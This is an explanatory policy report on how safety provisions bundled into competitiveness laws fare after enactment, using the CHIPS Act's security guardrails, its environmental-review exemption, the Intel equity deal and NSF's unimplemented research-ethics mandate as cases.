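# What happens to safety provisions bundled into competitiveness legislation

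## How safety provisions enter competitiveness laws and how they can fail afterwards

Competitiveness legislation aims to strengthen a country's industries against foreign rivals, usually through subsidies, research money, tax relief or lighter regulation. Many such laws also contain safety provisions, which are meant to prevent harm from a technology, including harm to national security, health, rights or the environment. Lawmakers bundle a safety provision when they place it in the same law, order or negotiated package as measures to promote an industry. For example, the US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 put security conditions on subsidies for semiconductor factories, and the EU AI Act of 2024 combined duties on makers of risky AI systems with measures to help European firms innovate.

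Even after a safety provision becomes law, legislators can decline to fund it, an agency can write a weak rule or none, and a later government can amend or revoke it. The industrial provisions of the same law can meanwhile proceed roughly as planned.

### Why legislators bundle

The great majority of bills in the US Congress die without a hearing. Safety bills are even harder to pass because the people they would protect rarely know they would benefit. Sponsors can get around this by attaching a safety bill's text to a bill that is going to pass. *Hitching a Ride* (Krutz, 2001) examines omnibus bills, which combine measures from unrelated policy areas. Such a bill has a nucleus with wide support, often the budget, and party leaders decide what else goes in. Debate centres on the nucleus, and members must then accept or reject the whole bill. From 1979 to 1994, leaders attached 16 percent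 of the 3,190 seriously considered bills to omnibus bills, nearly all of which became law.

Two of Krutz's cases illustrate the method. In the early 1980s several attempts to fund US contributions to four international development banks had failed, so leaders put the money into a budget bill, which passed easily. In 1985–86 President Reagan promised to veto a bill renewing the Small Business Administration, an agency he had long wanted to abolish. Congressional leaders moved the renewal into a package with measures he favoured, and he signed it.

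Competitiveness laws are often smaller and more coherent than these packages, but they work the same way, with the subsidy as the nucleus and the safety clause as the attachment. *Effective Lawmaking Behind the Scenes* (Volden, Wiseman and colleagues) finds that more bills now become law inside other measures than on their own. *More Effective Than We Thought* (Casas, Denny and Wilkerson, 2020) calls such bills "hitchhikers" and finds that more Senate bills pass as hitchhikers on House laws than pass alone.

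Bundling also helps the industrial bill. A legislator who is indifferent to chip factories but worried about foreign espionage may vote for the factories if the bill restricts what their owners can do abroad. This is ordinary logrolling, in which legislators trade votes on issues that matter less to them for support on issues that matter more. Bundling makes the trade safer. If the two parts were voted on separately, the group whose part came first could win its vote and then refuse to support the other's. A single vote removes that risk, at least while the bill is being passed.

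Legislators can also use bundling to remove safety rules. Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues (2025) note in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* that some Republican legislators tried and failed to attach a moratorium on state AI regulation to must-pass bills.

### What happens to the bargain after the vote

The opposing worry is that the safety clause depends on a coalition that wanted something else. *The Industrial Organization of Congress* (Weingast and Marshall, 1988) gives the classic example, in which legislators who want dams and bridges trade votes with legislators who want a steady flow of services from a regulatory agency. Once the dams are built, the first group has what it wanted, but the second still needs support for its agency every year. Later legislators, who face different incentives, may "amend, abolish, or simply ignore" the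 deal. In a competitiveness law, a factory subsidy is much like the dam and a safety office much like the agency.

Weingast and Marshall argue that Congress developed institutions, above all its committee system, to make such bargains last. But their model assumes that parties place no constraint on individual members, which seems a poor description of Congress today. Bargains also last better when legislators remember making them, and bundling tends to leave few who do. Krutz recounts that Senator Robert Byrd, when asked what was in a 1998 spending package, answered that "only God knows what's in this monstrosity". A clause that passes because few legislators noticed it will probably also have fewer defenders later.

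There is some reason to expect later politicians to leave safety provisions in place. Washington Monthly's *Repeal Proofing the Biden Administration* (2020) summarizes research on "post-passage" politics, according to which reversing a law is politically difficult because laws create groups that organize to keep them. The political scientist Eric Patashnik is more cautious, arguing in *Reforms at Risk* that the reforms that last are those that change the politics around them. Kelman (2008) points out in *How to sustain reforms* that Patashnik's book deals with reforms made for the general public without powerful interest groups behind them. Most safety clauses are also meant for the general public and lack such backing.

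In a 2021 interview with the Niskanen Center, a US think tank, Patashnik said policies last when their supporters have a stake in them, firms have made investments they cannot easily reverse, and opponents have been weakened. A policy is more vulnerable when it spreads its benefits widely but imposes large, short-term losses on a small group. Patashnik also cited a study by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, which put a federal programme's risk of dying or changing substantially at 4 to 5 percent a year in its first decade. About 15 percent of programmes die within 20 years. The study covered 2,059 programmes set up between 1971 and 2003, and according to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*, changes came faster when control of Congress switched parties.

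These figures describe whole programmes, but a legislature can repeal a single clause and keep the rest of the law. Patashnik's example is the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010. It survived ten years of attacks, but Congress repealed several of the parts that its designers thought most important for controlling costs. A popular subsidy may therefore protect a safety clause from repeal of the entire law but do little to protect it from an amendment aimed at the clause alone. Bundling can also help after enactment if it attracts votes from both parties, because laws passed with votes from only one party are more likely to be repealed.

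### Four kinds of provision

Safety provisions come in four main kinds, and an invented law can hold all of them. Suppose Congress passes a Battery Industry Act that provides $5 billion for new battery factories. Its safety provisions might be:

- A condition on public money. A company that accepts a factory grant must install fire barriers, and a clawback (a term that lets the government take money back) applies if it does not. The condition reaches only firms that want the grant.
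- An instruction to an agency. The Department of Energy must write a fire-safety standard within 18 months. Until it does, nobody outside the government has to change anything.
- A duty on companies. Every battery maker, subsidized or not, must test its products before sale and report fires. This has the widest reach, and it gives the most firms a reason to lobby for changes.
- A new institution. A Battery Safety Office tests products and advises the department. It needs staff and a director, and it needs money every year.

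Different kinds of safety provisions often depend on one another. If a duty to test refers to a standard that the department never writes, companies have nothing to test against, and an office without engineers cannot help the department write that standard.

### Negotiation

A safety provision can lose most of its content before anyone votes on it. Krutz describes omnibus packages as fragile bargains. Leaders who overuse them risk a veto or a revolt by their own members, so they tend to leave out very prominent measures, which members and the president want to consider separately. This suggests that the safety provisions included in bills written for other purposes are likely to be modest ones, or ones that negotiators have already softened.

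In the European Union, the decisive negotiation is usually the trilogue, a closed meeting of representatives of the European Parliament, the Council (which represents the member states' governments) and the Commission (which proposes laws). *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025) explains the process. The institutions held 973 trilogue meetings in the 2019–2024 term, although the EU treaties do not mention trilogues. Parliament's negotiators start from a mandate, and the parties bargain over a document with four columns, one for each institution's position and one for the emerging compromise. Parliament and the Council must then each approve the provisional agreement. Members of Parliament can still propose amendments, but any amendment that passes reopens the talks with the Council and puts the whole deal at risk. A safety clause that negotiators trade away during these talks is therefore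 hard to restore, even if a majority in Parliament would have kept it.

### Money

In US law, an authorization permits a programme and often names a spending level, while an appropriation supplies the money. Saturno (2023), in the Congressional Research Service guide *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*, stresses that an authorization by itself provides no funding. Congress may later appropriate less than the authorized amount, or nothing, even where the authorization reads "not less than" a certain sum.

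In the invented battery law, suppose that Congress wrote the appropriation for the factories into the act itself but only authorized the Battery Safety Office, at $50 million a year. The first three years could then look like this:

| Millions of dollars | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory grants, appropriated in the act | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Safety office, authorized | 50 | 50 | 50 | 150 |
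| Safety office, appropriated | 0 | 20 | 25 | 45 |

The factories receive all of their funding, but the office receives 30 percent of its authorized budget and cannot open until the second year. Nobody has repealed any part of the act, so someone who read only the act would think the office had $150 million.

The department cannot simply make up the difference from other funds. Saturno notes that an agency may not use money meant for one purpose to carry out an unfunded activity unless a law allows it. The agency's legal duties remain, because Congress does not repeal them by appropriating too little. Congress can also expressly forbid spending on something an earlier law requires. It can use the explanatory statement that accompanies a spending law to tell agencies how it wants the money divided, but the statement is not itself law.

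### Rules and enforcement

Most safety provisions leave the details to an agency. In the battery case, officials would have to decide which products count as batteries, what test a battery must pass and how large a fire a company must report. They can miss the deadline, or meet it with a rule so narrow that it covers few products. The contest over the law continues while the agency writes the rule, with fewer and better-informed participants. Patashnik, citing work on environmental laws, observed that opponents often weaken a law after enactment through lawsuits and lobbying, and that the real defeat frequently comes then.

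A strict safety rule can still fail at enforcement if the agency lacks inspectors or chooses not to impose fines. Conditions on public money can also be hard to enforce because the department that would have to claw back a grant often needs the factory to open for its own success, which gives it a reason to renegotiate with the company first.

### Amendment, revocation and preemption

A legislature can change a statute only by passing another one, which is slow. Executive orders, a US president's written directives on policy, are much easier to undo. They have the force of law when the president has authority from the Constitution or a statute, but a president cannot use them to spend money that Congress has not appropriated, and any later president can generally revoke them. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) traces one policy through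 four presidencies. George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors in 1992 to tell their workers that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the order in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed course again in 2009. A safety duty in an executive order could likewise be revoked whenever the presidency changes party.

Federal law can also override state laws. This is called preemption, and it rests on the clause of the US Constitution that makes federal law supreme. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023) distinguishes express preemption, where Congress writes the override into the text, from implied preemption, where courts infer it from a law's structure and purpose. A complete override displaces all state rules on a subject, including stricter ones, while a partial one might displace only weaker rules and so set a federal minimum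 that states may exceed. Congress can also add a savings clause to protect chosen kinds of state law. According to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*, the White House's 2026 framework for AI legislation would override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" but let states keep enforcing laws against fraud and laws that protect children and consumers.

### Four tests

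Since a provision can fail at so many points, "did it survive?" is too coarse a question. Four narrower tests are more useful:

- Whether the provision is in force, meaning that it legally binds someone now. A clause with a start date still ahead does not pass, and neither does one that a later law has repealed.
- Whether it has money. For a duty on companies, the relevant money is the budget of the agency that enforces it.
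- Whether anyone carries it out, by publishing the rule, inspecting the factory or withholding the grant.
- Whether it keeps its original substance, meaning that it demands about as much as the enacted text did. For losses during negotiation, the comparison is with the earlier draft.

A provision can pass some of the tests and fail others because different people control each one. In its first year, the Battery Safety Office is in force but has no money. Conversely, Saturno notes that Congress sometimes funds programmes after their authorizations have expired, and the appropriation is then enough legal basis to continue. An agency with a full budget may still not write its standard. A provision can also be in force, funded and diligently carried out after an amendment has exempted most of the companies it was written for, and it then fails only the fourth test.

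Delay differs from dilution for the same reason. Delay postpones a provision without weakening it, so the provision fails the first test for a while and may later pass all four. Dilution reduces what the provision requires but keeps its start date. Suppose that battery makers bring out 1,000 new models a year and that a duty to test them all is due to start in 2027. A two-year delay lets 2,000 models reach the market untested, after which the duty covers every model. An amendment that keeps the 2027 date but exempts 600 models a year lets fewer through at first, but the untested total reaches 2,400 in the fourth year and keeps growing.

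That comparison assumes that the delay ends when lawmakers promised it would. A postponed duty gives companies little reason to build test laboratories or hire compliance staff, the kind of hard-to-reverse investments that Patashnik associates with durable policy. Patashnik made a related point about the Affordable Care Act, which struggled early on partly because some of its main benefits arrived three or four years after enactment, while people could already see the costs. A delay also gives opponents of a safety duty more time to seek a weaker version before the duty has gained many supporters.

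## The CHIPS Act: security and environmental conditions on semiconductor subsidies

In January 2021 the US Congress created a grant programme for domestic chip factories but did not fund it. In August 2022 the *CHIPS Act of 2022*, Division A of the CHIPS and Science Act, appropriated $39 billion for the programme, with $19 billion for fiscal year 2022 and $5 billion for each of the next four years. The factory subsidies and the conditions attached to them therefore did not depend on a yearly vote. Division B, the research half, mostly authorized spending that later Congresses would have to appropriate.

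Some conditions are simple. Companies may not spend the money on dividends or share buybacks, and applicants must have a plan for security risks in their supply chains. The most demanding are two "guardrails". One limits the expansion of chip production in China and other countries of concern, and the other limits joint research and technology licensing with certain foreign organizations. Congress added the expansion limit in 2022, in the same act that supplied the money, according to the amendment notes to *Semiconductor incentives*, the section of the U.S. Code that governs the programme. The research limit was already in the 2021 law. A company that breaks either limit can lose its whole subsidy.

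### The limit on expansion

Before it receives a subsidy, a company must sign an agreement with the Secretary of Commerce. Under the U.S. Code, for ten years from the date of the award, the company and its corporate group may not engage in any "significant transaction" involving the "material expansion" of chip manufacturing capacity in a country of concern. These countries are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the Secretary can add others.

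There are two exceptions, both for "legacy" chips. A company may keep running its existing legacy plants, and it may build new legacy capacity that "predominately serves" the market of a country of concern. Logic chips, which do the computing, count as legacy if they are of the 28-nanometre generation or older.

A stricter draft amendment from Senator Cotton's office would have barred any transaction that expanded chip capacity in China. The words "significant" and "material", which the draft left out, gave the Commerce Department, as the programme's administrator, considerable discretion over what the limit would mean in practice.

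The department proposed a rule in March 2023, received 27 comments and published the final version that September as *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023). It set three main thresholds:

- An expansion is material if new floor space or a new production line raises a plant's capacity by more than 5 percent.
- An existing legacy plant loses its automatic exemption if such additions raise its capacity by 10 percent or more over the life of the agreement.
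- A plant predominately serves a market if at least 85 percent of its output, by value, goes into final products that people use there.

Suppose a subsidized company has a Chinese plant that processes 100,000 wafers a year (wafers are the discs from which manufacturers cut chips). The company may add space for another 5,000 if the plant makes advanced chips, or just under 10,000 if it makes legacy chips. To expand a legacy plant further, the company has to show that 85 percent of the plant's output ends up in products used in China or another country of concern.

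Chip companies wanted looser thresholds. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), their US trade body, argued in its *Comments to CPO on Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023) that the act expressly exempted existing legacy plants, and asked for more flexibility for companies that owned them. Other commenters proposed raising the 10 percent threshold to 15 or 25 percent and reading "predominately" as 50 percent, or 70 at most. The department refused all of these requests, arguing that a lower market threshold could let US money indirectly support a flood of Chinese legacy chips onto world markets.

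The industry did better on definitions. The proposed rule had counted new equipment as well as new space, so a company that raised a plant's capacity by more than 5 percent with better machines would have broken the limit. Companies objected that they upgrade machines all the time, and the final rule counts only added space and production lines. The department reasoned that floor space fluctuates less than output and is easier to monitor. This seems right, but the change also lets a company raise output in China by more than 5 percent inside its existing rooms, if export controls allow it to buy the machines. The department also dropped a proposed $100,000 threshold for a "significant" transaction and left the term to be defined in each company's agreement.

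A drafting error in the September definition could have undone the whole limit. The definition covered only the expansion of "an existing facility", so it seemed to allow a company to build a new factory in China. The Department of Commerce corrected the error in December 2023, before it had made any awards. It did not need further public comment, partly because Congress had exempted its work on this guardrail from the usual rulemaking procedures.

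### The limit on joint research

The second guardrail bars a subsidized company, for the term of the award, from knowingly carrying out joint research with a "foreign entity of concern", or licensing technology to one, if the technology raises national security concerns. Such entities include companies based in China and companies in which the Chinese government holds at least 25 percent of the votes, board seats or equity. The Secretary must tell companies in advance which technologies count, and the department did so in the 2023 rule.

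The department made more concessions here in the final rule. The rule exempts patent licensing, work on international technical standards, research within a corporate group, customer support, and the exchanges needed to have chips packaged abroad. Research already under way can continue if the company lists it in its agreement. The department rejected exemptions for fundamental research and for joint work between equipment makers and their suppliers because it thought such work could help a rival's military.

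Most of these exemptions look like reasonable corrections to a broad draft. Patents, for example, are already public. A more serious problem was that the statute's research limit binds only the company that receives the award, so a corporation could have a subsidiary take the subsidy while the parent did the forbidden research. The proposed rule had covered affiliates, but commenters objected that the statute did not allow this. The department instead put a condition in the award contracts that lets it recover money if a related company does research that the recipient could not. The Secretary "shall recover the full amount" of the award if the recipient itself breaks the limit, but may recover all, part or none of it if a related company does the research.

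### How a clawback would work

Under the expansion limit, a company must notify the Department of Commerce of any planned expansion in a country of concern, even one it believes is exempt, and its chief executive or an equivalent officer must certify the notice. The Secretary has 90 days to decide whether the plan breaks the agreement. If it does, the company has 45 days to prove it has dropped the plan, or the Secretary must recover the full subsidy. The Secretary can waive recovery if the company agrees to measures that reduce the security risk. The department declined to create a similar waiver for the research limit because the statute requires full recovery when a company violates that limit.

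The department expected "few, if any" violations. It estimated that the expansion limit would affect fewer than ten firms, which would send at most ten notices a year, and that reviewing them would cost about $110,000 annually. It also argued that monitoring would be cheap because the trade press covers new chip factories closely. That is plausible for factories, which take years to build, but much less so for joint research, which a few engineers can do without any visible construction.

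The act included money for enforcement. Commerce may use up to 2 percent of its CHIPS appropriation for administration and oversight, or as much as $1 billion over five years across the factory and research programmes. The department's Inspector General receives $5 million of this each year. The last of these payments is for fiscal year 2026, although unspent money can carry over. The expansion limits will run until 2034 or early 2035, so later Congresses may have to pay for the second half of the enforcement period.

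Outsiders can see little of this process. The U.S. Code forbids the department to publish information that it obtains from companies' records, with a few exceptions. If the Secretary finds a violation of the expansion limit, the Secretary must notify Congress within 60 days but does not have to tell the public. Congress also exempted the Secretary's work on this limit from the usual provisions for judicial review. The exemption makes it harder for companies to weaken the limit in court and for anyone else to sue over lax enforcement.

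The most thorough check will be an audit by the Inspector General, which the U.S. Code requires within four years of the programme's first payment. The audit must cover whether the Secretary has properly reviewed companies that use the legacy exceptions. The department announced its first final award in September 2024, so the deadline will fall in late 2028 at the earliest.

### Conditions from the president and the award contracts

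Some conditions had a weaker legal basis than the guardrails. In Executive Order 14080 of August 2022, reprinted with the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for the programme, President Biden told agencies to prioritise goals such as strong compliance measures, union jobs and investment in disadvantaged communities. The department set out its application requirements in a funding notice in February 2023. It then negotiated project milestones with each company and was to pay out each award in stages as the company reached those milestones.

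The Trump administration sought to renegotiate these contracts. In March 2025 President Trump called on Congress to "get rid of" the CHIPS Act, and later that month he placed the CHIPS office under a new unit meant partly to negotiate better deals. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators that federal money should cover about 4 percent or less of a project's value. TSMC and Micron brought their awards below that share by promising to invest more of their own money, and Micron received another $275 million.

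Congress did not repeal the act, and in 2025 it raised the accompanying tax credit for chip factories from 25 to 35 percent. Companies that claim the credit face a similar limit on expansion in China, so the increase probably made that limit more expensive to break. The guardrails did not change. The expansion limit was still in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibition on certain expansion transactions* in mid-2026, and Congress had amended the programme's main section only once since 2022, on environmental review.

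The executive order's priorities were less secure because any president could revoke them. They had apparently survived as of July 2026, when the Congressional Research Service still listed them among the criteria Congress might remove to speed up awards. The contract milestones turned out to be the weakest of these conditions, at least for Intel.

### The environmental exemption

The CHIPS Act did not need its own environmental clause, because federal funding can trigger an environmental review under an older law. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of their major actions before deciding on them, and a large grant to a private factory can be such an action. A separate law requires agencies to consider effects on historic sites. A chip company that accepted federal money could therefore face reviews it would have avoided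 by paying for the factory itself.

Congress removed most of this burden with the *Building Chips in America Act of 2023*. The Senate passed it in December 2023 and the House in September 2024, and President Biden signed it on 2 October 2024. Under the amended U.S. Code, a subsidy no longer leads to either review if the project meets any one of three tests:

- Work on the project began by the end of 2024.
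- The federal support is a loan or a loan guarantee.
- Grants cover no more than 10 percent of the project's estimated cost.

These tests are broad. Samsung's award of about $4.7 billion was 12.8 percent of its planned investment in Texas, above the third test's limit, but the project could still qualify if work had begun in time. The timing also helped the companies, because the department announced 18 of the 19 final awards for commercial chip factories after the exemption became law.

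The government was paying to bring chip production home quickly, partly for military reasons, and supporters of the exemption thought a long environmental review could delay the factories. Critics of the projects worried about their size, heavy use of resources and chemicals. In Clay, New York, where Micron plans to fill in more than 200 acres of wetlands, a community group has called for replacement wetlands and protection from toxic chemicals. In Peoria, Arizona, residents feared that industrial chemicals from a planned Amkor plant would pass through sewage treatment and reach farms and groundwater.

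There is fairly little evidence that reviews were delaying factories. The Congressional Research Service also attributes delays to late federal funding, shortages of skilled workers and weak customer demand. TSMC blamed a lack of specialized workers for a delay at its first Arizona factory, and Intel cited market demand when it postponed its Ohio factory from 2026 to 2030. Micron did reportedly change its schedule after federal feedback on its environmental plans, but its wetlands proposal required a review despite the exemption. The new law exempts only the decision to give financial support, so other federal decisions about the same site can still require a review.

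The exemption left some environmental protection in place. NEPA only requires agencies to study environmental harm, while other laws limit pollution. But for qualifying projects, Congress removed a review that would have informed residents and let them object before the government committed its money. It did so two years after the CHIPS Act, just before nearly all the final awards.

### Intel's award becomes a shareholding

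In November 2024 Intel won an award of about $7.9 billion for commercial factories. It also had a $3.2 billion award from Secure Enclave, a programme to supply the military with advanced chips. In August 2025 the government agreed to release $5.7 billion of the commercial award and the full $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a total of $8.9 billion, in return for a 9.9 percent stake in the company. Intel had presumably already received the other $2.2 billion or so of the commercial award.

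The Congressional Research Service summarizes the terms Intel described in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The government would pay the $5.7 billion "as promptly as practicable" and release Intel from the project milestones in its original contract. The existing terms for the Secure Enclave money stayed in place. The government also gained the right to buy another 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share if the company's stake in its chip manufacturing business fell below 51 percent. Intel's chief financial officer said the arrangement was meant to deter a sale of that business.

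The guardrails have a different legal basis from the milestones. The U.S. Code requires every recipient's agreement to include the expansion limit for ten years from the award. The Department of Commerce's rule lets the parties amend an agreement by mutual consent, but only in ways consistent with the statute. A government decision to take shares in a recipient is not among the statute's grounds for waiving the limit. On this reading, the limit binds Intel until November 2034, and the ban on using the money for dividends or buybacks also remains in force.

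Enforcement against Intel would be harder than before, however. Under the original contract, the department could stop paying if Intel broke its terms, which is much easier than recovering money a company has already spent. The government also now owns 9.9 percent of Intel, so if it recovered $1 billion from the company, its own stake would bear roughly $99 million of the loss. And Intel could argue that there is no "financial assistance" left to recover, since the government received shares for its money.

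Releasing Intel from its milestones is also hard to reconcile with a separate clawback for delay. The statute requires the Secretary to set start and completion dates for each project and to recover money progressively if the company misses them. The Secretary may waive recovery only after formally finding that the company could not have foreseen or controlled the causes of the delay, and must notify Congress. Weak demand for chips might not qualify. If Intel's award set a completion date for Ohio before 2030, dropping the milestones would not by itself satisfy the statute. Intel acknowledged in its filing that the courts, Congress or the administration could later void the arrangement.

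Other companies may get similar deals. In January 2026 the department signed a nonbinding letter of intent to give CHIPS money to USA Rare Earth in return for equity. GlobalFoundries, however, has said the government took no stake in it.

### Awards and the four tests

By the end of January 2025, the department had awarded 19 companies up to $30.7 billion for 40 projects, and two of the companies also received $5.5 billion in loans. Another 12 companies had preliminary agreements, worth about $1.6 billion in total, that were still not final in June 2026. The last project milestone is due in 2033. As of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no award that the government had publicly rescinded or reduced, so there was no publicly known clawback under either guardrail.

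That is weak evidence about compliance. The companies may be obeying, as the department expected, since few would risk billions of dollars for a somewhat larger plant in China. But a company that proposed a forbidden expansion could have dropped the plan or negotiated a security agreement without the public learning of it.

| Provision | In force | Money | Carried out | Original substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
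| Expansion limit | Yes | Yes, with the last new money in fiscal 2026 | Rule issued and agreements required for all 19 awards; no publicly known clawback | Mostly kept; equipment upgrades no longer count |
| Joint research limit | Yes | Same budget | Rule issued; violations are hard to detect | Narrowed by exemptions, but extended to related companies by contract |
| Environmental and historic review of subsidized projects | Only for projects outside the 2024 exemption | No dedicated money in Division A | Some reviews continue because of other federal decisions | Largely lost for exempt projects |

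The security guardrails have done well by these tests. They passed the first two almost automatically, because Congress wrote them into the statute and appropriated the money in the same act. They also had natural supporters, since many legislators voted for the subsidies out of concern about China. Environmental review had no such link to the programme's purpose, and it slowed the construction that Congress was paying for. There has not yet been a comparable public conflict over the guardrails, such as a major recipient threatening to abandon an American factory unless the government lets it expand in China.

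## The CHIPS and Science Act: the research ethics mandate and the money that did not come

Congress put another safety provision in Division B, the research half of the CHIPS and Science Act. Section 10343, "Research ethics", required the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research in most fields of science, to make grant applicants address the risks their research might pose to society. NSF had until 9 August 2024 to add this requirement to its instructions for applicants. It missed the deadline, and its current instructions still don't include the requirement. Over the same period, NSF carried out several other sections of the act, including demanding ones on research security.

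### What Section 10343 requires

The section, now in the U.S. Code's title *The Public Health and Welfare*, rests on the idea that some dangers of a new technology are already visible at the stage of basic research. It directs NSF to do four things:

- Revise its proposal instructions within 24 months of 9 August 2022 so that proposals include ethical and societal considerations, and weigh these when it reviews a proposal.
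- Consult outsiders and write clear guidance on what counts as a "readily foreseeable or quantifiable" risk.
- Fund research on the ethical and societal implications of the work it supports, and on ways to reduce the risks.
- Encourage grant recipients to update their account of the risks in their annual reports.

Suppose a chemist asks NSF for money to build software that designs new molecules. Under the section, she could explain that someone might use the software to design poisons, propose to restrict access to it, and name a toxicologist as a partner. If she saw no foreseeable risk, she could write that. The scientists reviewing her proposal might comment on her answer, and NSF would consider their comments.

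Almost every step of the mandate has a qualifier. Proposals must include these considerations only "where such considerations are applicable", and they "shall factor into award decisions" only "as deemed necessary by the Director". The list of what applicants might write about begins with "may include, as appropriate". NSF could probably have complied by adding one paragraph to its instructions and giving the answers little weight.

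Some supporters expected much more. David Guston, who had directed an NSF-funded centre on nanotechnology and society, called the section historic in *Making the Most of the "Ethical and Societal Considerations"*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*. Congress had never asked NSF to consider such questions across everything it funds. But Guston quoted the phrase "shall factor into award decisions" without the words about the Director that follow it, which greatly weaken it.

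The discretion seems to have been deliberate. Representative Haley Stevens, the senior Democrat on the House research subcommittee, presented the provisions as consistent with scientific self-governance, in which researchers work out how to handle the ethical problems their work raises (*CHIPS and Science Opens a Door for Society*, Issues in Science and Technology).

Congress set no consequence for missing the deadline. No default rule would take effect, NSF would lose no money, and the Director would not have to explain the delay. A court can order a federal agency to take an action it has unlawfully delayed, but someone would first have to show that the delay had harmed them. That is hard to show when the harm is a risk that an applicant overlooked but might have noticed without the delay.

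### The missed deadline

NSF sets out its rules for applicants in the *Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide*. A new edition took effect on 20 May 2024, less than three months before the deadline. The University of Rochester's *NSF PAPPG 24-1 Highlights* (2024) attributes most of the changes to the CHIPS and Science Act, so the new edition would have been the natural place for the ethics requirement. In its summary of the edition, NSF (2024) named several sections of the act that it was carrying out, but Section 10343 was not among them.

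NSF took its first public step 18 days after the August 2024 deadline, when it published the *Request for Information on the CHIPS and Science Act Section 10343* (2024) in the Federal Register. One of the request's seven questions was how NSF could add ethical, social, safety and security considerations to its instructions for proposals and its review of them, and what problems this might cause.

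The notice gave 15 November 2024 as the closing date, which NSF later moved to 13 December. The later date appears in *Request for Information on the CHIPS and Science Act Section 10343*, a letter to researchers that NSF has since archived. The letter set no new date for revising the instructions. NSF said only that it would use the responses "at its discretion" to inform future programmes and funding.

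*FASEB Responds to RFI on Implementing CHIPS and Science Act* (Seger, 2024) reports that the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology (FASEB) answered three of the request's seven questions and pointed to methods the National Institutes of Health already used. The American Educational Research Association also replied, on the last day for responses (AERA, 2024).

NSF published a draft of its next manual for comment on 12 December 2024, one day before the ethics consultation closed, so the draft could not have taken account of all the responses. In its *Response for Comment Request* (2025), COGR, an association of more than 220 research universities and institutes, went through the draft chapter by chapter. It objected to details of the research-security rules, the data-sharing forms and even the obligation to put the NSF logo on expensive equipment, but did not mention an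 ethics requirement. Either the draft had none, or it had one so light that the universities saw no reason to complain.

NSF never issued that edition. In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on federal grants that led the White House budget office to start rewriting the government-wide grant rules. NSF decided to wait for the new rules, as it explained that December in *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025).

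The deferral does not explain the absence of an ethics requirement, because NSF could still have added a paragraph on societal risk. In the same notice, NSF said it would keep issuing policies to "implement statutes" while the manual was on hold, and it made 16 changes at once. Several carried out research-security sections of the CHIPS and Science Act, and others dealt with drones, refunds by cheque and the use of AI tools in research misconduct.

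NSF is now preparing a replacement manual. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) announced a draft on 24 June 2026 and invited comments until 24 August. In a presentation that July, NSF (2026) said it had based the new text on the December 2024 draft. It planned one more round of comments and hoped to issue the final version early or midway through fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026.

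The new version seems unlikely to fill the gap. FASEB, which had taken part in the ethics consultation, filed eight pages of criticism. *Comments of the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology* (2026) covers peer review, grant terminations, travel, publication costs and research security, but not societal risk. This is only indirect evidence, and NSF could still add a requirement before it finishes the manual.

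### What applicants must write today

The current instructions, in NSF's *Chapter II*, list the sections that a full research proposal must contain, and none of them concerns risks to society. The closest is "Broader Impacts", where applicants describe how their project could benefit society. NSF's examples include better science education, a more competitive economy and stronger national security. Applicants must also say what benefits would follow if the project succeeded, but they don't have to discuss harm it might cause.

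Guston cites the philosopher Adam Briggle's complaint that this criterion treats all impacts as positive, although innovation produces losers as well as winners. The emphasis on benefits may become stronger. The National Science Board sets NSF's policy on reviewing proposals, and its *NSF Merit Review for a Changing Landscape* (2026) recommended keeping the criterion and trying to rename it "Societal Benefits".

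NSF does require institutions to certify that they follow federal policy on life-science research that others could misuse, and separate rules protect human subjects and laboratory animals. These checks do not come from Section 10343, and they apply only to particular kinds of research, so the chemist with the molecule-designing software might not have to say anything about poisons.

The section is still law. PolicyRisk's *§19052 Research Ethics* reproduces its full text as of April 2026, with every duty intact. NSF's director is therefore still legally required to revise the instructions, and the revision is more than two years overdue.

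NSF did more to fund the research required by Section 10343. In 2024 it announced more than $18 million for 44 teams under ReDDDoT, a programme on the responsible design, development and deployment of technologies. That is about $410,000 a team, and roughly 0.2 percent of NSF's budget for the year. In its letter asking for comments, NSF named ReDDDoT as an existing source of money for work on ethical and societal risks. But the programme fits the statute only loosely, because Section 10343 requires studies of the implications of NSF's own research, while ReDDDoT covers responsible technology more broadly.

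NSF has since archived the programme's 2025 call for proposals, which leaves future funding in doubt, though existing grants may still be running. Section 10343 says that NSF "shall make awards" of this kind but sets no number, sum or date, so the agency could argue that a single round was enough.

### Research security in the same act

Division B also contains several safety provisions meant to stop foreign governments from exploiting American research. NSF had to implement them through the same manual and with the same annual budget.

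| Section | What it requires | When NSF applied it |
|---|---|---|
| 10632, foreign talent programmes | Senior researchers certify that they do not belong to a "malign" foreign recruitment programme, and repeat this every year of the grant | May 2024 |
| 10339B, foreign funding | Universities report each year any support of $50,000 or more from sources linked to countries of concern | May 2024 |
| 10634, training | Senior researchers complete research-security training | Announced July 2025 |
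| 10339A, Confucius Institutes | NSF gives no money to universities that have contracts with these Chinese-funded centres, unless the Director grants a waiver | Announced July 2025 |
| 10343, ethics | Applicants address risks to society, where applicable | Not applied |

The foreign-talent section is the closest comparison, because Congress gave agencies the same 24 months to put it into effect. NSF did so about 11 weeks before the deadline. NSF also made researchers who belong to a foreign-talent programme covered by the section ineligible for senior roles on its projects. A researcher who lies on the certification can face prosecution, and NSF can suspend or end a grant when someone breaks the disclosure rules. An applicant who overlooked a societal risk under Section 10343 would face no penalty.

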